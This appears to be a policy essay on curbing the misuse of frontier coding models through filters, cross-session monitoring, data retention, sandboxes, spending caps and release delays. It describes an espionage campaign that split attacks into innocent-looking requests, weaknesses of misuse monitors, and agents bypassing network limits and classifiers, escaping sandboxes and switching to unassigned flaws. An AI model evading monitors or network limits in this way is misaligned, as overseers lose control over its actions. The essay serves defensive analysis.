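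If Astra's weights were stolen, its trained refusals would go with them. The refusals would give some protection against a thief who only runs the model, but they wouldn't last long against one who could train it further. OpenAI's own specialised models show that training can make a model willing to do what it used to refuse. OpenAI has encrypted Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and tightened access to them, which protects against theft more directly than training the model could.

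Theft isn't a strong argument against releasing Fable 5, however. Anthropic would have the weights on its servers for Mythos 5's vetted users even if it had never sold Fable 5 to the public. Selling Fable 5 widely may mean keeping copies in more data centres, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which probably adds some risk. But most of the risk of theft comes from training the model at all, and a developer can avoid it only by not building the model or by building it without the skill. The public release mainly adds the risk that the filter fails, because a very large number of people can try to make it fail.

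## Can misuse be recognised when each request looks like ordinary coding?

A filter that checks each request separately can miss an attack even when it works as intended. Security work consists largely of ordinary programming tasks, so a harmful project can be made up of requests that the developer's rules each allow. A monitor that looks at many requests together can sometimes recognise the project, but it needs stored records. Because misuse is rare, nearly everyone the monitor flags will be innocent unless it is extremely accurate.

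### Where the evidence of intent is

A maintainer and an attacker could both ask a coding model to test a parser with a 65-character name. The difference is in the rest of the project, in whose system they run the test against and what they do when the parser crashes. A classifier that reads only the one request doesn't have this information.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes the same problem with language models that monitored an agent operating a computer. Copying an image can be part of a backup or a covert theft, and a monitor that saw only the individual actions mistook such a theft for harmless work. It identified the theft when it could also read the agent's reasoning about the task.

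The evidence may also be spread over several sessions or accounts. A company can in principle examine everything that passes through its own models, but not what the same person asks a rival's model. Nobody monitors an open-weight model running on the person's own computer.

### The campaign Anthropic found in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Each task given to Claude Code looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms.

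Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It doesn't say which system detected it or when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, and Claude took in far more data than it wrote out. These patterns appear only across many requests. Anthropic cites them as evidence that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

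The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Anthropic's monitoring found the GTG-1002 campaign, though apparently after some of the break-ins had succeeded. A campaign that large is easier to notice than a small one, and nobody knows how many Anthropic missed. The company could see only what went through Claude. But the campaign predates Fable 5's filters, which would probably block some of the exploit work that Claude did for the group.

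### Rare misuse and false alarms

Rare misuse causes the same problem for a monitor as for a filter. Suppose a developer monitors 1,000,000 coding sessions, of which 100 are misuse. The monitor catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. These numbers are invented, but a 1% false-positive rate would be good by the standards of the research described below.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
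|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are real. Catching all 100 misuses would raise the share to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless sessions.

If the developer blocks every flagged session automatically, it interrupts about 111 innocent sessions for each misuse it stops. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the block does. Handing one question to a slightly weaker model is a minor inconvenience to a programmer, whereas closing an account could stop a company's work. So the developer can reasonably automate mild responses, but shouldn't ban anyone because of one flag.

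At ten minutes each, checking the 10,089 alarms by hand would take about 1,700 hours, or a week's work for 42 people. Reviewers would find a real case about once in every 112 alarms, and would probably start dismissing alarms out of habit.

A second automated check helps a lot. If it clears 98% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 200 false and 81 real alarms remain, or about 47 hours of work. But a second check of the same session is likely to repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so it needs new information, most obviously from the rest of the user's activity.

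### Judging a whole session

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*) tested how much reading the whole conversation helps to detect misuse. They generated about 6,200 synthetic agent transcripts, some with a harmful project spread over many messages and some harmless. In most of their 17 set-ups, a language model read the transcript as it unfolded and scored how suspicious it was. The harmful projects weren't specifically about hacking.

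Each monitor could flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. A flag counted as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. The results below are for projects spread over a conversation, with Google's open model Gemma 4 as the monitor.

| What the monitor judged | Harmful transcripts flagged | Flagged in time and not too early |
|---|---|---|
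| The agent's latest message, with no history | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for the overall intent of the tasks | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a separate step had picked from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold for each column separately, so a monitor may not achieve both figures at one setting.

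Reading the history cut the share of missed projects from 22% to between 4% and 7%. Nearly all of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. Flagging preparation can stop an attack sooner, but preparation is also the part that most resembles ordinary work. Of the 21 early flags the researchers inspected, one came in a conversation that had contained nothing harmful up to that point.

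Even when told to judge the agent's actions, most of the models that the researchers used as monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. So the monitors were partly reacting to how alarming a conversation sounded.

A 10% error rate is also far too high for real traffic. In the hypothetical million sessions, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms and 96 correct ones. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that misuse is much rarer in real use than in their benchmark, and that good benchmark results don't show how well a monitor would do against someone trying to evade it.

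### Linking sessions and accounts

Linking a user's sessions reduces false alarms because few harmless users trigger a monitor repeatedly. Suppose the million sessions in the earlier example are spread across accounts with 20 sessions each, and the 100 misuses belong to five accounts. Suppose also that the monitor now catches only 30% of the misuse sessions, because each looks ordinary, and still flags 1% of the harmless ones.

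If the developer investigates only accounts with at least five flagged sessions, it has a 76% chance of catching each misusing account, so it can expect to find about four of the five misusing accounts. It would probably raise no false alarms among the nearly 50,000 harmless accounts. A weak monitor used this way does far better than the 90% monitor did on single sessions.

The calculation assumes that false alarms happen at random, which they don't. An honest penetration tester or malware analyst may set off the monitor in nearly every session, so counting repeated alarms makes them look more suspicious. The calculation also assumes that each attacker uses one account.

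Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for campaigns that use several accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then represents the session's content as a list of numbers and uses it to group the session with similar ones from any account. Most requests go no further, so about 99% of traffic is barely delayed. If a request is fairly suspicious by itself, or its group contains enough moderately suspicious sessions, another language model reads the related sessions together and decides whether to refuse the request.

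To test this, the researchers hid simulated cyberattack campaigns among ordinary conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One session at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Linked sessions | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
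| 100 | One session at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Linked sessions | 66% | 1.5% |

Linking also cut false alarms from 9.0% to 4.3% of harmless conversations when the aim was to catch 85% of campaigns in the larger stream. Brown and colleagues report that this advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, though the table doesn't show this yet.

Even with a 1.5% error rate, the linked monitor would wrongly refuse about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations in the researchers' example of the larger mix, which has only 272 harmful ones. Misuse is a hundred times rarer in the hypothetical million sessions than in that example. So linking is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate, but these results don't support letting it block people automatically.

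Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. The researchers conclude that a determined attacker can still hide evidence. But the monitor caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, which it wasn't designed for, because the testers reused variants of the same trick across accounts. This could help detect private jailbreaks that nobody reports, since developing one leaves a trail of failed attempts.

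### Checking identity

Account linking works better when accounts are hard to open. Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker can create as many as he likes. If each account required a government ID or a registered company, as the trusted access programmes do, an attacker would struggle to use many accounts, and a banned user couldn't easily return under a new name. The developer has to verify who people are, because the operators of GTG-1002 claimed to be security professionals and Claude believed them.

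An identity check establishes who opened an account, but somebody else may be using it now. Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some recent attempts at misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that these attempts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Identity checks therefore can't replace monitoring. Requiring them for a general coding model would also burden every ordinary programmer in order to inconvenience a few attackers.

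### Keeping records for 30 days

In June 2026 Anthropic began retaining Mythos-class traffic for 30 days, partly because sessions can't be linked over time unless someone keeps them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two examples of what the records are meant to reveal: people who send hundreds of variations of a prompt hoping one will work, and espionage or extortion campaigns. Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it isn't enough.

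Anthropic deletes data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Thirty days is more than long enough for an investigation like the one into GTG-1002, but it would not cover the earlier stages of a campaign that ran for months before the first alarm.

The rule also doesn't follow the models' skill very closely. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed only Fable and Mythos models in November, although Opus 5.5 had caught up with Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's cyber tests. Customers can use Opus 5.5 under zero-retention agreements. Its filters still check their requests, but Anthropic has no stored conversations to search for a pattern.

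### The objections

Many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that the new rule overrode those agreements for Mythos-class models, with no way to opt out. Law firms hold privileged material and banks hold non-public information, and rules limit who may see either. A coding model's logs would also contain source code and, if the customer used the model for security work, descriptions of unfixed flaws, so attackers would have reason to steal them.

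Anthropic replies that by default no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic also says it never trains on business customers' data without permission. These controls reduce the risk of snooping, but they don't help a customer whose obligations forbid sharing the data at all.

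Individuals have a privacy objection too. Anthropic already kept the conversations of people on its consumer plans, so the June rule changed nothing for them. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* describes a 404 Media investigation into contractors whom OpenAI pays to read excerpts of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI removes names and addresses first, but admits that its filter can miss unusual identifying details. The contractors work to improve the chatbot, not to look for misuse, so the case is weak evidence about safety monitoring. But it shows that removing names isn't a complete safeguard when people read stored conversations.

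This objection is stronger because most alarms are false. In the hypothetical example, a reviewer of flagged sessions reads the work of about 111 innocent people for every misuser. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn against treating their results as proof that such monitors are ready for real traffic.

The best reply is that the alternatives also burden innocent users. A developer that can't look for patterns has to make its filters stricter or withhold the model. Forrester notes that Anthropic also wants the data to reduce false alarms in its filters, which would help the programmers those filters interrupt. That is a reasonable argument for keeping records, but a much weaker one for letting people read them before automated checks have removed most false alarms.

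### When the customer keeps the logs

OpenAI's answer to the confidentiality objection is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It is for business customers whose prompts and answers OpenAI has promised not to keep. The conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI is developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they raise an alert, the customer gets all of it, and OpenAI gets only the category and severity. A customer that disputes the result can choose to share the conversations.

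"Zero retention" here means only that OpenAI keeps no data; others may still keep some. An analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) points out that a system must store some information to detect behaviour over time.

Anthropic has since moved to a similar design, which it calls Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company had predicted its original policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Business customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but they can now store it in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of it. Both Anthropic and the customer receive an alert, but only the customer can read the transcripts.

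Customer-held logs work well when the customer is also a victim, for example of stolen credentials or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to find the culprit and knows better than Anthropic what its staff normally do. The design is much weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the developer would have to decide whether to cut off a paying customer without seeing the evidence, knowing that many alarms are false. Neither company's announcement explains how it would connect a campaign spread over several customers, whose records are stored separately.

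The design also leaves investigation to the customer. A large bank has a security team that can do it, but a small software firm may not. The scans Metz describes search stored data, so they may find an attack only after it has happened. Filters on individual requests are still needed to stop what they can in real time.

Both systems were still in early use in late November. Private Safety Processing had reached only a small group of companies, and OpenAI had given no date for a wider launch, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Anthropic released an early version of its system on 23 November. Until the full system is available, eligible customers can use Fable models for their own internal applications with no retention, and Anthropic is relying on the kind of checking it has called insufficient for those customers' requests.

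OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which would process requests inside isolated hardware so that the company couldn't read them even while its model was answering. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team building it, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and that it gives firmer guarantees than a written policy. He counts appeals among the open problems. If a customer says a flagged project was authorised testing, OpenAI could check only the records the customer chooses to hand over.

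## Would limiting code execution, network access and autonomy help?

Besides using filters and monitoring to stop misuse, a developer could weaken the coding agent itself so that it can't run programs, reach the internet or work for hours unattended. Blocking code execution would probably hinder vulnerability discovery the most, but it would also make the agent far less useful to programmers. Limits on time and spending would interfere less with ordinary repair work. Most of these limits wouldn't apply to API customers, because they run their own tools.

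### Running the code

A model that can only read the parser from the earlier example may suspect that a 65-character name will overflow the buffer, but it can't be sure, because another part of the program might reject the message first. If it can run the program, it can test this by sending the message. If the buffer doesn't overflow, the model can check how far the message got and work out what stopped it.

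*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) measures how much this feedback helps. The system, in which several AI agents search for flaws together, found 36 of 40 known vulnerabilities. Without its dynamic analysis tools, which report what a program does while it runs, it found 28. The whole drop came from the 12 hardest cases, where it found one instead of nine. The agents could no longer tell whether their inputs reached the suspect code. The system's fuzzers seem to have kept running in this test, so removing all code execution would probably reduce the number found even further.

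Code execution also makes long runs worthwhile. According to The Decoder, AISI found that extra computing helps most where agents can check their own work, for instance by testing an exploit. On a medical test that offers no such check, every model stopped improving within the standard computing budget.

### Fuzzers and debuggers

A fuzzer tries inputs far faster than a model can, but it gets stuck at checks that random changes rarely satisfy. A model can read the check and write an input that passes it, which the fuzzer can then vary until it triggers a bug. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes Gondar, which combines the two to test Java programs. Together, the fuzzer and the model found seven vulnerabilities that neither found alone.

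In *FuzzingBrain V2*, one of the system's two fuzzers mostly saved time. Without it, the system still found 35 of the 40 flaws, but in one test mode finding a flaw took an average of 24 minutes instead of 12.

Debuggers matter more for exploits because they show what is in memory at the moment of a crash. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the difficulty of debugging as one reason attacks on the Linux kernel are so hard for AI agents.

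A developer could leave fuzzers and debuggers out of its product, but this would achieve little as long as the agent can use a command line. Good fuzzers and debuggers are free, and a capable coding model can write a simple fuzzer itself. Wang and colleagues gave their agents no special tools for analysing vulnerabilities, but a few started fuzzing anyway.

### Internet access

A model doesn't need the internet to write an exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's models a command line, a text editor and 18 recent security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, but no internet access. Claude Mythos Preview turned eight of the patched flaws into working exploits, the first in just under an hour. Working offline from compiled binaries, it then tried 21 flaws in the Windows kernel and built eight exploits that gave an ordinary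 user full control of the machine.

The researchers had already supplied what a connected attacker would have downloaded, including the patches and decompiled code. Anyone who wants an exploit can do the same, so a network limit would only add some copying and pasting.

Network access matters much more when the agent attacks a live system itself. AISI's testers gave Mythos Preview access to simulated networks and told it to attack them. The group that misused Claude Code in 2025 used it against real organisations at several operations per second. If Claude had been offline, the operators would have had to run each command and paste back the result, making that speed impossible. Cutting network access could therefore hold back automated break-ins while doing almost nothing to limit bug-finding.

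### Long runs

In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model gained an average of 9.62 of the 16 capabilities on ExploitBench in uninterrupted runs and 10.14 when the software prompted it to keep trying. This small difference might suggest that persistence hardly matters.

The comparison measures only what Opus 5 gains from being told to continue. Both versions allowed 300 turns (rounds in which the model acts and sees the result), so the comparison doesn't show the effect of a 50-turn limit. Results for other models are mixed. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, found that GPT‑5.5 could build a primitive inside the browser engine from 13 flaws without prompting and 22 with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's number fell from 16 to 8 with prompting. Mythos Preview achieved full exploits on 18 flaws without prompting and 16 with it.

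A product that pauses until the user types "continue" therefore wouldn't be much of a barrier, and a short script could type it anyway.

A strict cap on the number of turns looks more promising. When Mythos Preview fully exploited a flaw, it usually had primitives inside the engine within about 40 turns but needed 110 to 200 turns to finish. A limit of 100 turns would have stopped those exploits before they were complete, but it would not have prevented the early stages.

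But an attacker could save the model's notes and start a new session. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar for finding and fixing flaws. After a failed run, a fresh copy of the model received a summary of the attempt and an explanation of why it had failed. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 10.6% to 15.4%. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can still complete a long exploit when the work is split across sessions.

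### Time and money

Extra time helps the strongest models most. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successful exploits within half an hour and made almost no further progress in a six-hour limit. Mythos Preview went from 127 after two hours to 204 after six and was still improving, according to *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, a research centre involved in the test. Mythos Preview's main two-hour result was 157, and the 127 seems to come from a separate run. Chance or small differences in set-up can therefore change the count by about 30, much less than the 77 gained in the last four hours.

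Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with two-hour and six-hour limits, and reports that it approached Mythos 5 in the two-hour test. Anthropic doesn't make that claim for the six-hour test, so Mythos 5 may have made better use of the extra time.

Shi and colleagues varied the time and spending allowed per task. Their agents got a program's source code and had to find a flaw, prove it by crashing the program, and fix it without breaking the program's tests. The figures are the share of 615 tasks the agents completed under each limit.

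| Model | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 minutes | $1 | $5 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 13.9% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 0.4% | 11.0% | 19.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT‑5.2‑Codex | 8.3% | 15.3% | 20.7% | 4.4% | 14.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 20.8% | 22.6% | 4.7% | 17.4% | 22.6% |

In the three time columns, Opus 4.5 had no spending limit and the other models had a $10 limit. Shi and colleagues conclude that larger budgets bring diminishing returns, which is true of Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but Opus 4.5 gained more in its last half hour than in the previous half hour.

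Their results for the newer Opus 4.6 are the best evidence that a budget limit can greatly hinder the search for unknown flaws while hardly affecting the repair of known ones. When the researchers supplied the crash and asked only for a fix, the model succeeded on 84.1% of tasks with a $10 limit and 85.8% without one. When it had to find the flaw first, the limit cut its success rate from 62.6% to 37.9%.

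The computing limit was very low, however, and a higher one would reduce performance by less than the cut in computing suggests. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on its simulated networks grows log-linearly with computing, with no plateau. Each doubling of the budget therefore adds roughly the same amount of progress, and halving it removes only that amount. This fits AISI's expectation that a larger budget would have improved Opus 5's results too.

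### Many agents at once

Running many agents in parallel mostly saves time. Twenty agents can read twenty files in the time one agent takes to read one. Repeating the same attempt helps less than the earlier calculation with 100 independent attempts implies. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the vast majority of tasks that failed once failed again when the model retried without guidance.

Stronger models also need fewer attempts. Xiao and colleagues ran 50 attempts on each of the 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview produced a working crash on every attempt for seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one. A cap on parallel runs would therefore become less useful as models improve.

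Combining different models helps more. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 exploited 91 flaws in common. Another 56 were exploited only by Mythos Preview, and 26 only by GPT‑5.5. All the models together, including the six-hour runs, exploited 239. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could limit such combinations, because each controls only its own model.

### What programmers would lose

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix the parser, and the agent adds a line that rejects any message in which `n` is 64 or more. That stops the overflow, but it also rejects names of exactly 64 characters, which the program is meant to accept. An agent that can run the program can catch this mistake immediately by trying names of 64 and 65 characters, but otherwise the programmer has to find it.

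The 65-character test is also the proof of concept for the vulnerability, so a product that lets the agent test the fix also lets it demonstrate the flaw. Allowing the agent to run only the project's own tests wouldn't solve this, because writing new tests is part of its job and a test can run any code.

Agents that can't test their work are also harder to trust. Shi and colleagues found agents that claimed to have fixed a flaw but hadn't checked, even though they could run the code.

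Large token budgets also help both attackers and ordinary programmers. AISI found that about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks were solvable only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. It also found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on a test of ordinary software engineering by about 25%. A cap low enough to block the longest attacks would also interrupt large programming jobs, such as moving an old program to a new database.

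### What Claude Code and Codex allow

Claude Code and Codex restrict their agents mainly to protect the user. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes an optional sandbox for shell commands, the text commands that an agent uses to run programs. The user turns the sandbox on and chooses which files and internet addresses commands may touch, and the operating system enforces the choice. By Anthropic's mid-2026 documentation, the settings are:

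- **Files:** sandboxed commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds.
- **Network:** Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new internet domain. In auto mode, which relies on a classifier in place of constant prompts, Claude names the addresses it needs and the classifier reviews them.
- **Approvals:** the user can let sandboxed commands run without prompts or keep the normal ones.

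The sandbox doesn't cover everything that happens in a session, and it doesn't run directly on Windows. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Codex had stricter network limits. By default, local commands could write only in the project folder and had no internet access, and Codex needed the user's approval to exceed those limits.

Anthropic describes its sandbox mainly as protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. An agent that follows them could steal the user's passwords or download malware. Anthropic argues that both file and network limits are necessary, because an agent that can reach the internet can send out stolen files, and one that can change system files can remove the network limit.

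These defaults work well against that threat because the user wants the limits to hold. They don't stop a user who is the attacker, because the attacker can approve the agent's requests. For misuse, the most important default may be whether the agent can run unattended. Anthropic says that engineers there with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and found a complete exploit in the morning. Approval prompts every few minutes would have required someone to stay awake, but the engineers could have switched them off.

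### Customers who bring their own tools

The main objection to product limits is that they don't apply to customers who use the model through the API. There, the model replies with a request to run a command. The customer's own software runs the command on a machine the customer chooses and sends back the output. The developer sees the text sent in both directions but can't remove a debugger from the customer's computer or disconnect it from the internet.

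Building such software takes modest effort. Lee and Brumley's program for running models on ExploitBench is about 1,300 lines long and uses the same simple setup for every model. With this program, Mythos Preview achieved all 18 of its unprompted full exploits.

The official products still help somewhat. When GPT‑5.5 ran in Codex, it built primitives inside the browser engine from 20 flaws and completed its only full exploit. In the simple set-up, it built primitives from 13 flaws. An attempt cost about $10 on average in Codex and $51 in the simple set-up. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6% of tasks in Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands, an open-source alternative that uses up the model's memory by reading whole files.

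Limits on the product would make attacks harder and less reliable for people who don't build their own set-up well. They would restrain a curious teenager more than a criminal group with one good programmer. A developer could close the gap by barring API customers from connecting tools, but most companies that build coding products on these models need to connect them.

### Limits on the account

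Every customer needs an account, and the developer controls it. Xiao and colleagues say the remaining obstacle to exploiting newly patched flaws is a few thousand dollars and API access. A spending cap on the account would affect both.

Suppose a developer lets new accounts spend only $500 a month until they verify their identity. Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, so one exploit would take one account four months, or four accounts one month. Merely crashing the Windows kernel cost about $120 per flaw, so one account could do that for four flaws a month. The cap would therefore limit exploits much more than discovery, as a developer would want.

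A spending limit would also get weaker as prices fall. GPT‑5.5's full exploit in Codex cost only $17.80. A software company with a dozen busy programmers could spend more than $500 in days, so the model's developer would have to raise the company's limit quickly. Attackers would then have more reason to steal a business account than to open their own.

If a company's API key works only from approved addresses on its own network, a thief who copies the key can't use it elsewhere. This restriction doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside the network. Someone with his own account can approve his own address, but he then has to keep using an address that investigators can trace.

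Rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use in an hour or a day, are harder to set usefully. Mythos Preview produced all eight Firefox exploits within about 12 hours, while the median patch in that study took 19 days to reach users. To delay the slowest exploit until after the median patch, the developer would have to slow the model about 38-fold, which programmers would not accept. A mild rate limit would still force an attacker to wait or to spread the work over more accounts, and the extra accounts would give monitoring more to detect.

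Fees, identity checks and usage caps would not stop a state, which can afford the fees and supply convincing identities. But they would deter amateurs and make organised criminals easier to notice, and most ordinary programmers would never reach the caps. They are therefore a better tradeoff than taking code execution away from everyone.

### When agents get past the network limit

Companies also rely on network limits to contain their own agents, but these can fail easily, as events in 2026 such as the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents showed. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company, it found that the model occasionally tried to get round network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. Together with attempts to bypass safety classifiers, these made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. In these cases the model was trying to finish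 the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that the model had a goal of its own.

That motive makes the problem hard to train away, because developers want agents that look for another route when the obvious one fails. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured the hidden string that proves a break-in 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it used a different flaw from the one it was given. Sometimes an agent decided the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another. An agent that responds to a blocked connection the same way will look for gaps in the block.

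Stronger models may also be able to break out of the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox depends on the operating system, and the kernel tasks in ExploitGym required agents to escape from a sandbox by exploiting the Linux kernel. GPT‑5.5 did so 22 times, and eight of its exploits still worked with the standard defences on. This was much easier than escaping from an up-to-date machine, because the agents were given a known flaw and told to get out. Even so, a developer shouldn't count on the agent's own machine to enforce the limit. A firewall that blocks all but a short list of addresses is harder to defeat if it runs on separate equipment that the agent can't log in to, and its logs show when an agent has tried to get past it.

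## When does cyber capability justify delaying a whole model?

A developer that doesn't trust its filters or its limits on the agent can hold back the whole model, including its coding skill. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026, and the US government once forced Anthropic to. The case for waiting is strongest when a model is much better at building attacks than anything already on sale and the developer has a specific task to finish during the delay. The case weakens within months, because rivals catch up long before the world's software is secure.

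### What the time is for

After someone reports a flaw, the maintainer has to confirm it, write a patch and publish it, and then everyone who runs the program has to install the patch. Just Security estimates that installation alone takes weeks to months. An attacker with a strong model needs far less time. Mythos Preview built its first working exploit from a published Firefox patch in under an hour. If defenders get the model first, they can finish part of the repair work while attackers still have weaker tools.

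There is a lot of patching to finish. The roughly 50 organisations that first joined Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, according to Anthropic, or about 200 each on average. If a team fixed 20 a week, a figure invented for illustration, it would need ten weeks to clear 200, but only nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Some members surely found far more flaws than others, but Anthropic also called checking, disclosing and patching the bottleneck.

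Another reason to wait is that a release can be hard to undo. A developer can't recall published weights, though it can shut off a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every customer almost as soon as the government ordered it to, but it couldn't withdraw anything users had already made. An exploit written during the three days Fable 5 was on sale would keep working until the victims patched. For a hosted model, then, the danger of a hasty release is mostly the harm that users do before the developer notices.

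Filters also need testing, and a company can recruit far fewer people to test them than will attack a public product. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* calls the cautious roll-out of the Mythos models justified but points out that anyone can try to jailbreak the guardrails of a public model, and that somebody apparently did shortly after Fable 5 came out. A delay gives private testers more time but can't reproduce the public's attempts, so the need for testing no longer justifies a delay once private testers stop finding new holes.

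### What the wait costs other people

Fable 5's filters interrupted only sessions that looked risky, which were under 5% of the total. A delay withholds the model from everyone, including web designers and biologists who would never trigger a filter.

Delaying a whole model also keeps it from most defenders. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. After that month's expansion, Glasswing had about 200 members. Anthropic chose them well, since many of the new members maintain software that other organisations rely on, and a patched browser protects people outside the programme too. But a hospital with a badly configured network needs someone to examine that network, because a vendor's patches won't fix the configuration.

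The choice of members was also political. Just Security describes European allies as sidelined and reports that the Trump administration was resisting Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations. It also predicts that many small organisations will move to cloud services run by the few companies with early access, which would make them safer but more dependent on those companies.

### The delays of 2026

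| Model | What customers couldn't get | How long | Ground | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The whole model, outside Glasswing | 7 April to 9 June (63 days) | Misuse by users | Anthropic released Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, with filters |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Both models | 12 to 30 June (18 days) | A US order over a way round Fable's filters | The government lifted the order |
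| GPT‑6 Astra | The whole model | August to September | Possible "critical" cyber capability | OpenAI released it with most offensive help blocked |
| GPT‑6.1 Astra | The whole model | From 28 September | The model's own unauthorised behaviour | OpenAI brought out GPT‑6.2 in November |
| Anthropic's next frontier models | General release | Announced on 30 November | Filters below Anthropic's standard | No end date announced |

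Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer choosing to wait, and Anthropic ended the wait abruptly. On 2 June it said it still knew of no safeguards good enough for a general release, and a week later it released Fable 5. Anthropic may not have wanted to announce the product early. But it had also asked for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and by its own account it launched Fable 5 with filters that caught too much, in order to release sooner. So it seems to have kept its requirement for strength and relaxed the one for precision. That trade is defensible, because harming other people through weak filters is worse than annoying customers with imprecise ones. But it means that the length of a voluntary delay depends on a standard the developer can change.

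Astra's delay was shorter. In August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached Critical, the top level of its safety policy, and held up the launch. That assessment hadn't changed when Astra went on sale in September. OpenAI hadn't weakened the model, but now relied on its refusals and on classifiers to withhold only exploit work instead of delaying the whole release.

### How Fable 5 went offline

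On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a statement reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had cited national security authorities, and that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own staff.

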